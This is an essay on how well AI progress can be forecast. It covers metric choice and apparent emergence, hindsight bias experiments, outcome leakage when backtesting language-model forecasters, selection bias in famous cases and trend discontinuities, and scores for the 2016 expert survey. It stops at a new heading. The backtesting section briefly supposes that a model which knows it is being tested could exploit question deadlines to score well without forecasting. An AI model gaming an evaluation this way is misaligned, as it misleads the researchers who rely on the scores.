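The model improves by the same amount in every row, but its exact-match score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern when they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models. When they instead counted the wrong symbols in each answer, the sudden gains became gradual. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, one of which was exact match. By choosing a suitable metric, they were able to produce apparent emergence in image-processing networks too.

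These models are now several generations old, but the arithmetic still holds. Even so, the sudden rise in score is real for some purposes. Someone who needs a correct sum cannot use an answer with one wrong digit, so exact match may be the right metric even though its scores jump.

The gradual metric helps only forecasters who know how to convert it into the score that matters. Here the formula is known, so someone who expects *p* to reach 90% can predict an exact-match score of 35%. But the conversion magnifies small errors. If *p* turns out to be 87%, the score is 25%, and if *p* is 93%, the score is 48%.

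Real tests often have no such simple formula. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40% is marked correct if no other option gets more than 35%, but wrong if another gets 45%. The score therefore also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, which a forecaster has to predict too. This dependence weakens the link between a model's size and its score.

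Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's shell-game objection, since a smooth trend in prediction error often doesn't carry over to useful tasks. But 39% is well above zero, and Christiano's proposal would show in advance which tasks people expect to be predictable.

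### When the test itself changes

Naming a metric beforehand still leaves the forecaster some freedom, because developers often replace a test before systems reach the threshold. The forecaster then has to convert old scores into new ones. Costa's August 2026 audit shows how much this conversion can depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems with scores on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He fitted a line predicting the new scores from the old ones on several scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the new test shifts every score by the same amount on that scale.

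The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), 1.31 on the ordinary percentage scale, and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. On the logit scale, an analyst could reasonably treat MMLU-Pro as a harder version of the same test, but on the other two, the relationship between the tests seems to have changed.

None of these slopes measures progress over time, and a slope of 1.98 does not mean that systems improved twice as fast on the new test. Suppose a system scores 50% on MMLU-Pro and 80% on MMLU, and its successor scores 90% on MMLU. The linear and logarithmic slopes both imply that the successor will score about 63% on MMLU-Pro, while the logit slope, though the smallest of the three, implies about 69%.

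Six systems are also too few to show which scale is right. The 95% interval for the logit slope runs from 0.79 to 1.16, and Costa calculates that a comparison of this size could reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more from a slope of 1. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 23 systems with scores on both tests. MMLU-Pro changed the questions, the answer options and the amount of reasoning required, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability, whichever scale is used.

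The 62 systems in the preprint are a selected sample of AI releases. Within that sample, an analyst would have fewer independent metrics to choose from than the number of results suggests. Of the 71 quantitative results that Costa counted as substantive, 52 came from one programme, METR's measurements of time horizons. By his concentration index, the 71 results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks or methods have a flaw, it could affect all 52 results, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 52 independent confirmations would be.

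## How does knowing the outcome change what seems to have been foreseeable?

An analyst who fixes the metric, scale and threshold before looking at any data still knows that AlphaGo won. To judge without hindsight bias whether a forecaster in 2014 could have expected that win, the analyst has to imagine not knowing the result, and people seem to be bad at this.

### Four endings to one war

The best-known experiments on this are in the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying how the war had ended. Each of these groups was given a different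 outcome, so three of the four outcomes were false.

| Outcome | Probability given by readers told no ending | Probability given by readers told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The last column adds up to 171%, although the war could have had only one of these endings. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four events, which gave 24 comparisons like those in the table. In all 24, readers who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and this effect was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

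The ending readers were told also affected which facts they thought mattered. They rated the importance of each fact in the passage from 1 to 7. In one version, readers told of a British victory rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78, compared with 4.11 for those told of a Gurkha victory and 4.28 for those told no ending.

Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets two of each colour. The estimated chance of blue on the fifth draw is then 50%. If that ball is blue, the estimate should rise (to 57%, if every mix seemed equally likely at the start), but 50% was still the right forecast before the draw. Similarly, AlphaGo's win is good evidence that Go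 was easier for machines than many people thought, but not that a forecaster in 2014 should have known this.

Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students, who had also read an ending, to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than readers who did not know the ending. Another group guessed the answers of students who had not seen an ending, and overestimated them by 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly below the original 10.8. An analyst who sincerely tries to set aside what happened next may still make almost no correction.

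### Misremembered forecasts

Forecasters who look back at their own predictions have a related problem. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten, and then to say which outcomes they believed had happened.

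Of the students asked about two weeks after their forecasts, 67% tended to remember giving those outcomes higher probabilities than they had. Of those asked after three to six months, 84% did. The difference is only borderline significant, and the later figure counts some students twice, so this is weak evidence that the bias grows with time.

The errors in memory could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the typical remembered probabilities. On that line, a student who had given an event 30% would remember about 65% if she believed it had happened and 26% if she believed it had not. A 30% forecast of an event that happened has a Brier score of 0.49, but a forecaster who graded herself on the remembered 65% would get 0.12. The line is rough, since some of its points are based on five or fewer judgements.

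The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. By their own account, 10% of the events to which they had given no chance did happen. Yet of the remembered probabilities below 30%, very few were for events they thought had happened. A forecaster who forgets her surprises has little reason to widen her error bars next time. Such lapses of memory are also a reason to check Levy's account of naming 1997 for computer chess against the article he wrote thirty years earlier.

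The bias was much weaker for events that students thought had not happened. Only 57% remembered rating those events less likely than they actually had, which is not clearly different from chance. If the same is true of AI, hindsight distorts accounts of milestones that AI reached more than accounts of trends that stalled.

### How strong is the evidence?

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.36 to 0.42). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than 65% of people who do not. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an earlier review of 122 studies, reported a correlation of 0.17 and described the effect as small. That correlation corresponds to about 0.35 standard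 deviations for groups of equal size, so the two reviews roughly agree.

The average hindsight effect across all these studies may be too high an estimate for the history of AI, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues' successful 2021 replication had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), one of the failures, repeated the experiment in which readers had to ignore the ending. It found no significant difference among 431 Brazilian participants, and an effect of only 0.12 across all the comparisons combined. The other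 failed replication, from 2024, looked at depressive symptoms, as Seda's did, and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two may not be independent. Many other studies support hindsight bias in general, but the 9.2 points that Fischhoff found when readers tried to ignore the ending may not be typical.

### What reduces it?

In their research review *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) distinguish three forms of the bias, though they call the evidence for separating them sparse. Memory distortion is misremembering one's own earlier judgement. A Go programmer who said "ten years" in 2014 might later recall having said "five". Inevitability is the belief that the event had to happen, for example that AlphaGo was bound to win once Google had paid for enough processors. Foreseeability, in their sense, is a person's belief that they could have predicted the event themselves.

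A written record of the forecast corrects the programmer's memory but not the belief that AlphaGo was bound to win. Most analysts of old milestones never made a forecast they could misremember, so the forms of hindsight bias that should concern them are inevitability and foreseeability.

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, reports that telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. Expertise does not reliably protect against the bias either. According to Roese and Vohs, a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but a 2004 one, which included more studies and defined expertise more tightly, found no relation.

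The remedy Roese and Vohs consider consistently effective is to explain how other outcomes could have happened. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues tested it on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct before making their estimates. Roese and Vohs report that giving a reason why each diagnosis might be correct reduced the bias but did not remove it.

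In several experiments, people who had to think of two ways things could have turned out differently showed less hindsight bias, while people who had to think of ten found it difficult and took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering two or three alternatives at most.

Guilbault and colleagues found less encouraging evidence, as studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not find smaller effects than other studies. But this comparison groups different remedies together, so ineffective ones could hide the benefit of one that works. Researchers may also have tried remedies where they expected the bias to be strong, which would hide a benefit too. Explaining how other outcomes could have happened takes little effort and is worth doing, but an analyst should expect some bias to remain.

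### Looking back at AlphaGo

These experiments were about wars, patients and diplomacy, so applying their results to AI history is an inference. An analyst in 2026 might ask whether a forecaster in early 2014 could have expected a program to beat the Go champion by the end of March 2016.

An analyst who knows that AlphaGo used deep neural networks and tree search looks for early papers on those methods. Suppose a forecaster at the time could have read 40 papers on promising approaches to Go, four of them about neural networks. If the analyst finds those four through AlphaGo's reference list, every paper she reads points towards what happened. The forecaster would have had 36 others to consider, without knowing which could be ignored.

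Next, the analyst looks for people who made predictions. Yamashita's forecast for Go was only a year off, but that alone is not enough reason to quote him as the person who understood the trend. If 22 people had each named a different year from 2014 to 2035, one would have been exactly right whichever of those years the milestone was reached in. The analyst also needs to know how many people made forecasts and what reasons they gave.

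Finally, she decides what the forecaster should have taken for granted. Suppose that in 2014 there was a 25% chance that a rich company would make a serious attempt in time. With such an attempt, the chance of success was 60%, and without one it was 5%. The forecast should have been

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 19%

An analyst who treats the attempt as obvious because she knows it happened will think the right forecast was 60%. She will overestimate how foreseeable the win was and think a forecaster who said 19% was badly mistaken.

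To use the remedy, she could write down two reasons a program might not have beaten Lee until 2020. DeepMind might have spent its processors on another game, or its neural networks might have stopped improving at the level of a strong amateur. Then she should ask what someone in 2014 could have known that made either one unlikely. If they could have known very little, the forecaster was right to put substantial probability on a later date.

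### When surprise hides what people knew

Knowing the outcome can also make an event seem less foreseeable than it was. In the Nixon study, about 60% of one class remembered assigning higher probabilities to events that did not happen than they actually had, so they remembered being more surprised than their forecasts justified. The result was not statistically significant, but Fischhoff and Beyth had a plausible explanation. Many people had expected more from the trips, and the students may have remembered the disappointment and adjusted their memory of their forecasts to fit it.

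Roese and Vohs report that a surprising outcome can increase hindsight bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. By this reasoning, AlphaGo's win might have seemed unforeseeable on the day and almost inevitable a year later, once articles had explained the neural networks and the hardware.

How foreseeable an event seems afterward may also depend on a person's role in it. Roese and Vohs suggest that people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say they could not have foreseen it, which protects them from blame. Bystanders more often claim that they knew it would happen. The developer of a rival Go program that suddenly fell behind might therefore describe AlphaGo as more of a shock than a spectator would.

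Someone can also make both errors about the same event, by believing that AlphaGo was bound to win and that nobody could have known it would. Forecasts recorded on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol conflict with both beliefs. The crowd on Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, so it considered a win likely but far from certain.

### Hindcasts that already know the answer

A mechanical hindcast does not rely on memory, which hindsight can distort, but the analyst still chooses the years and the scale. For speech recognition, those choices moved the predicted crossing from 2003 to 2020. An analyst who knows that the real date was 2016 may find a choice more sensible if it gives a date close to that, just as readers who knew that the British had won gave more weight to the officers' caution. A rule written by someone who did not know the outcome would avoid this problem, but nearly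 everyone who could write a good rule for Go has heard of AlphaGo.

Some researchers now use language models in place of a simple rule. They give a model a question as it stood at a past date and score its answer against what happened, a procedure called backtesting. This avoids waiting for new forecasts to resolve, which can take months or years, but the model may have read about the outcome during training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to use only information from before a certain date fails because language models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge predate it.

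Even a modest amount of recall can look like skill. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It remembers the outcome of 30 and gives those answers almost full confidence, and it says 50% to the rest. Its average Brier score is

0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175

This score is clearly better than the Brier score of 0.25 from assigning 50% to every question, although the model has not forecast anything. Famous milestones make especially bad test questions because a model's training data probably mentions them many times.

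The 2026 paper proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, finding out when each became known, and keeping only those known before the cutoff date. This would remove a claim such as "AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016". It might not remove true facts from 2014 that the model picked because they point to AlphaGo's victory. The analyst's reading list has the same problem. Training a model only on older text prevents it from learning the outcome, if the dates on the text are right. For financial forecasts, *The New Quant* (2025), a survey, recommends training data filtered by collection date and reasoning that cites evidence published before the decision.

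Search tools can also leak outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that later information can get past a search engine's date limit. In one example, the results included an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. The article did not describe those events, but its presence in the results was a clue to them.

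The choice of questions can also give away answers. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down in 2024. Forecasters that year could reasonably have been asked many questions about its 2025 results, but someone writing questions from 2025 news reports will find few articles about the company and probably leave it out. Similarly, AI questions written from March 2016 news would name AlphaGo and Lee, revealing to a model answering as if it were 2014 that a serious challenger was coming.

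A question's deadline can reveal its answer. In 2026, a researcher can already score the question "Will a machine do this by 2030?" if a machine has done it, but usually not if none has. A model that knows it is being backtested could therefore answer yes to every such question and be right each time. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test, which would exclude this one until 2030.

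## Are the famous cases chosen for steady progress or for surprise?

Analysts who pick cases from memory tend to choose the ones people have kept talking about, just as questions written from old news stories favour whatever made the news. Chess, Go and ImageNet all became standard examples in this way, though probably for different reasons. Chess has decades of ratings that rise fairly steadily, which suits an author who wants to show that extrapolation works. AlphaGo won years earlier than many people expected, so Go is useful for arguing that extrapolation fails.

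Fame can therefore bias a study in either direction. In the earlier example of 100 extrapolated trends, 40 crossed on time, 20 crossed early and 40 never crossed, so the forecasts were 40% accurate overall but 67% accurate among the crossings. Now suppose that a historian hears only about famous crossings, and that an early crossing is four times as likely to become famous as one that came on time. If one in ten of the on-time crossings becomes famous, the historian hears of 4 on-time crossings and 8 early ones, and finds an accuracy of

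4 / (4 + 8) = 33%

This is below the true figure, even though the list still omits all 40 trends that never crossed. Other rules for which trends become famous produce very different figures for the same 100 trends.

| What tends to become famous | Relative chance of fame (on time : early : never crossed) | Accuracy among famous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any crossing | 1 : 1 : 0 | 67% |
| Early crossings | 1 : 4 : 0 | 33% |
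| On-time crossings | 4 : 1 : 0 | 89% |
| Failures to cross | 1 : 1 : 4 | 18% |

If early crossings were three times as likely to become famous instead of four, the accuracy among famous cases would be 40%, which is the true figure. But the historian would have reached it by luck, and still wouldn't know that some trends never cross. Unlike a complete list of crossings, a list of famous ones doesn't give even an upper limit on accuracy unless the historian knows how likely each kind of crossing is to become famous, and the list doesn't include that information.

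### Does clean data mean steady progress?

In 2021 Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to measure how much of the progress in computer chess came from better software and how much from bigger computers. He acknowledged in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that chess was not the field most relevant to future AI, but he chose it for its unusually long history and unusually clear, consistent measures of performance.

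A commenter distrusted Christiano's use of chess as an example, arguing that its unusually long history implies unusually slow progress and that its consistency "looks like more selection bias". In the commenter's view, Christiano had picked a field that improved through many small tricks, while in other fields a single paper might cut the computing power needed by 20 orders of magnitude. The commenter added that if Christiano had picked chess only because it was easy to measure, the results would probably be useless.

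Christiano apparently wrote the reply, since its writer offered to pay "similar bounties" for studies of other problems. He agreed that board games are a selected group, in which progress started early because there was an obvious simple thing to try. But he thought the data were clean mainly because chess has one measure of performance that stays the same, while researchers in image classification have moved on to harder and harder tasks. People also find chess interesting and have worked on it for a long time, which in his view makes the data cleaner without making chess a worse analogy.

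This defence works if the quality of the records is unrelated to how steady the progress was. Suppose 50 research fields progress steadily, 50 progress in jumps, and 20 in each group have long, clean records. An analyst who studies only those 40 fields will correctly find that half progressed steadily. But a jump can end a record, because researchers replace a test when programs suddenly master it. If only 5 of the fields with jumps have long, clean records, compared with 20 of the steady ones, the analyst will find that 20 of 25 fields, or 80%, progressed steadily. Christiano's remark about image classification is a reason to worry about this, because researchers in that field moved to new tasks as their programs improved.

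Christiano also said he knew of very few huge breakthroughs on problems that people already cared about. In the cases he could think of, the breakthrough had come before the problem mattered. If that is generally true, long public records tend to begin after the biggest jumps, so they look steadier than a field's whole history would. But they may still be the right kind of record for forecasting a milestone that many people already care about.

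The commenter's objection also matters more when an author cites chess to show that AI progress is regular, because the author may have chosen chess for its regularity. Christiano wanted to measure the contribution of software, and chess can help with that even if few fields are as regular.

### Six kinds of algorithm

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reduces the dependence on one game by collecting evidence on game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems, machine learning and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be made true). The data were often noisy, but improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. The gains from better algorithms were between half as large and about as large as the gains from better hardware.

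Grace described the study as a set of first glances at areas where improvement was easy to measure. She warned that the problems people write about may be the ones that have improved fastest or slowest, and that an author's motives affect which problems appear in a report. One of her sources on physics simulations, for example, was written to make the case for large-scale simulation, which was a reason to pick examples where software had made a big difference.

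In recent competitions, satisfiability programs had improved by 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem, but retrospective surveys that used problems chosen after the fact showed significantly faster progress. In mixed integer programming, which is optimisation where some quantities must be whole numbers, some algorithms had roughly doubled in speed every year. Over a decade, a program that improves by 10% a year becomes about 2.6 times as fast, while one that doubles in speed every year becomes about 1,000 times as fast. Satisfiability and mixed integer programming are different problems, so selection may not explain the whole gap, but Grace noted that mixed integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much.

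These examples show selection for speed more clearly than selection for smoothness. The satisfiability results also suggest that progress looks smoother when an analyst averages over more problems. The yearly gains in the competitions came from improvements that varied widely between problems, so a forecaster tracking a single problem would have seen a much rougher trend than one tracking the average.

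The date of a study also matters, because even a study that chose its fields carefully could end just before a jump in one of them. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, but her data stopped in 2013. Christiano estimates that, measured in stones, the strongest program of 2017 was seven or eight years ahead of that trend.

Grace recommended relying more on competitions than on retrospective analyses, and more on problems singled out early than on problems chosen after some progress. She thought an unrepresentative sample could still be useful, because a sample of fast-improving algorithms can show how fast progress gets at the high end. AI Impacts later used the same reasoning in a study of jumps in progress.

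### A search for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for cases in which a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its trend. According to AI Impacts (2019), the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They had no formal procedure for choosing among the suggestions and warned that their cases were probably "heavily skewed in favor of having more large discontinuities".

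AI Impacts measured a discontinuity by calculating how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, then subtracting the years that had actually passed. In one of its illustrations, a metric stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, a discontinuity of 95 years. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out. AI Impacts calls discontinuities that pass this test "robust".

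AI Impacts' main page counts 38 trends, though Grace's (2020) blog post summarising the results gives both 37 and 38. Twenty of the 38 (53%) contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 (32%) contained a robust jump of more than a century. Ten events caused all the robust jumps of that size, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons. Before 1945, the power of explosives per unit of weight had roughly quadrupled in about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then multiplied it by more than 2,000. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that they delivered more explosive power per dollar, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion about destruction per dollar.

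Some innovations became famous without causing a jump. Penicillin caused no discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling, and the two AI trends, chess and ImageNet, contained no discontinuity either. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but two obscure earlier gins seem to have made much bigger jumps, though the records are sparse. Grace's impression was that big jumps and fame had some connection, but not a close one. That makes it hard to defend any particular figure for how much surprise adds to fame, including the four-to-one ratio used above.

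Someone watching the right trend can sometimes predict a jump. The first intercontinental missile, tested in 1957, cut the time needed to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that a missile has to fly extremely fast to travel that far without power. Anyone who saw that rockets were improving faster than aircraft could have predicted that delivery time would drop sharply once rockets had the range. A list of discontinuities therefore overstates how often forecasters could not have seen a jump coming. But a forecaster in 1940 would have had to pick rockets out from other possibilities without knowing, as Grace did in 2020, that they were the trend to watch.

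### What the upper limit assumes

AI Impacts found a robust jump of more than a century in 32% of the trends in its sample. It treats this figure as a loose upper limit on the frequency among all technological trends, because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, so their sample should contain more of them than a fair sample would.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 trends contain a big jump, so the true share is 10%. A search that favours jumps might find 10 of those 100 and 18 of the other 900. The analyst would then see jumps in 10 of 28 trends, or 36%, and would be right to call that an upper limit. But the limit can fail if the analyst studies only part of each trend's history.

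| How the analyst picks trends | Jumps the analyst can see | Share of trends with a visible jump |
|---|---|---|
| Favours jumps | All | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Favours jumps | Half | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| At random | All | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| At random | Half | 1 of 20 (5%) |

In the last row, the supposed upper limit is only half the true share. The argument therefore assumes that searching for jumps added more of them to the sample than gaps in the records removed. AI Impacts mentions these gaps. It studied some trends for fairly short periods. The ImageNet trend, for example, covers only the contests from 2010 to 2012.

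It is also unclear how much the search favoured jumps. Grace wrote that many suggested discontinuities turned out not to be discontinuous, while the researchers found others where they had not particularly been looking. She concluded that their efforts to find jumps had not been very effective. If so, the sample may be less skewed towards jumps than AI Impacts intended, and the true share could be close to 32%, or above it if the gaps hid enough jumps. Grace ended up thinking that discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

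With only 38 trends, chance could also have affected the result. A sample share of 32% would have a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 47% if the trends were independent, but they were not, because a single event could count in several trends. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, for instance, appears in the trends for both passenger travel and military payloads.

Even a correct limit applies only to trends like the ones it was based on. The 16 metrics that AI Impacts classified as product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A chess rating measures roughly what a chess program is for, so it probably belongs with the metrics that jumped less often. A limit based on all the metrics may therefore be too high for AI benchmarks.

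The count also depends on the curve the researchers expected a trend to follow, which was usually a straight line or an exponential. By that standard, the steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead and would drop off the list of ten events. The upper limit accounts for how AI Impacts chose its trends, but not for the freedom to choose a curve afterwards.

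### Famous predictions

Collections of old AI predictions have a similar bias. A bold prediction that failed, such as Simon and Newell's that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years, is easy to quote. If experts in the 1960s made careful predictions that turned out roughly right, few people would repeat them. Suppose that out of 100 predictions, 10 were bold and all wrong, while 90 were cautious and 30 of those were wrong. The true error rate is 40%. If later writers quote nine of the bold predictions and nine of the cautious ones, three of which were wrong, readers will see 12 errors in 18 predictions, or 67%.

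Correct predictions can also become famous. An outsider who made an extraordinary claim and was right makes as good a story as an expert who was spectacularly wrong. A collection of such stories would make outsiders look more accurate than experts, even if the two groups were equally accurate overall.

Researchers can reduce this bias by collecting predictions regardless of how well known they are. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards, which two researchers had assembled through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The experts' predictions contradicted one another considerably and looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

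Flamboyant errors are therefore not the only reason for the poor reputation of AI predictions. But the database contains only published predictions, so an expert who thought that nobody could give a date would not be among the 95. The results also provide little evidence about milestones such as a win at Go. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that predictions had failed or conflicted, but not how many years each one had missed by.

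### A catalogue of electronic components

For technologies, a catalogue can serve as the sampling frame, the list from which researchers draw their cases, as the literature search did for predictions. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in the October 2026 preprint *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. Components don't need to be famous to be listed, but they do have to be put on sale, so designs that failed before going on sale are missing.

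M'Hamdi and Jeong use "capability" to mean a measurable property of a type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. To enter the broad sample, a capability needed at least 1,000 records for its type of component and at least 320 recorded values. It also had to have changed by at least 0.15 on a base-10 logarithmic scale in the direction being considered, which is an improvement of about 41% where higher values are better. Of 907 candidates, 556 met these requirements. M'Hamdi and Jeong then reviewed what the measurements meant and selected 206, but later set aside two because the data mixed incompatible measurements, leaving 204.

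Requiring a minimum change selects on the outcome, much as Farmer and Lafond's test for falling costs did. Of the 661 candidates with enough records, 105 (16%) had changed too little to qualify. Engineers may have tried and failed to improve some of these properties, while others may not have needed improvement. Either way, the 204 cannot be used to estimate how often a capability stays flat for its whole recorded history. The review removed even more candidates than the change requirement did, and it relied on judgement instead of a fixed threshold.

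The preprint's most striking figure comes from 29 capabilities that M'Hamdi and Jeong chose by hand for closer study, not from the broad sample. For each year, they took a value near the best available (the 99th percentile, where higher is better) and tracked the highest such value so far. They counted an advance when this maximum rose by more than about 26% from one usable year to the next. They treated advances in consecutive years as a single episode, and 49 of the 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted only one year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% when they varied the required rise from about 12% to a doubling.

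Most episodes will be short whenever advances are uncommon, so their shortness doesn't prove that technology advances in sudden bursts. If every year independently had a 22% chance of an advance, an episode would end after one year 78% of the time, even if progress had no tendency to come in bursts. A year with too few records also ends an episode, which makes some episodes look shorter than they were. And not all 29 capabilities changed suddenly. Memory clock speeds improved more gradually, and one measure of voltage regulators hardly moved.

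M'Hamdi and Jeong used the broad sample for a test that is closer to the question of forecastability. They trained a statistical model on earlier years and had it give the probability that each capability would advance in the following year. The model knew only the capability's own history, such as its recent gains and the time since its last advance. Across 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023, advances occurred 262 times, or in 11% of cases, and the model's Brier score was 0.0980. Answering 11% every time would have scored

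0.11 × 0.89 = 0.098

so the model's probabilities were no better than that constant answer, although a real forecaster would have had to estimate the 11% in advance. Adding 20 facts about the wider market, such as the number of products and the competition between manufacturers, made the score worse, at 0.1048.

These were advances of 26% or more in electronic components, with no fixed threshold to reach, so they are not milestones like a win at chess or Go. A forecaster might also predict a capability's level ten years ahead quite well without knowing when it would jump. Still, M'Hamdi and Jeong did not pick the 204 capabilities for their fame, and each capability's history barely helped their model predict the year of its next large advance.

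## How well did forecasts fixed in advance do?

A list of questions about AI milestones written before the outcomes are known includes milestones that people might otherwise forget. If machines fail to reach one, it stays on the list and counts against anyone who expected it. Researchers have now scored several such lists, and a few groups have published trend lines early enough to be tested against later systems.

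### The 2016 survey

The most studied list comes from a 2016 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 352 respondents were researchers who had all published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a high-school history essay. Respondents either estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a task, or estimated its chance after a fixed number of years.

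Alexander compared the experts' median date for a 50% chance of AI managing each task with the year it did so. He found that six tasks came earlier than expected and six later, which suggests that the experts had no consistent bias. But he was counting in 2023, when a task expected in 2026 could be early but not yet late. All six early tasks had a median date of 2026, as did nine others (respondents seem to have favored the round figure of ten years).

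A fairer test uses only the 11 tasks with median forecast dates up to 2023. The experts had given AI at least an even chance of doing each of these by then, and Alexander judged that it had done five. The forecasts were therefore about right or slightly too optimistic.

The Brier score can use all 32 tasks. Another reviewer calculated it in February 2023, using the probabilities that the experts' medians implied for five and a half years after the survey. The reviewer judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks, so the experts scored 0.21. The table compares this with some alternatives.

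| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' medians | 0.21 |
| The same medians with every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| The same medians with every wait divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| The experts' dates shuffled among the tasks, on average | 0.27 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| 31% for every task | 0.21 |

The experts scored better than they would have if they had predicted much earlier or much later dates for every task. They also scored better than they would have with their dates shuffled randomly among the tasks, so they had some idea which tasks were easier. However, someone who had answered 31% to every question would have done equally well. Nobody could have known in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, but the result shows that the experts' distinctions between tasks added little to their score.

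The reviewer rounded most probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Interpolating between the experts' dates instead still gives a score of about 0.22. The expected number of tasks is then 9.2, close to the ten that AI had managed, but this total hides two large errors.

| Tasks | Expected | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten involving games or robots | 4.1 | 1 |
| The other 22, mostly language, perception and mathematics | 5.1 | 9 |
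| All 32 | 9.2 | 10 |

The experts overestimated progress in game-playing and robotics and underestimated it in nearly everything else, but the errors happened to cancel, so the total was right. An accurate total would have been little help to a company deciding whether to invest in robots or in writing software.

### Which tasks had AI managed?

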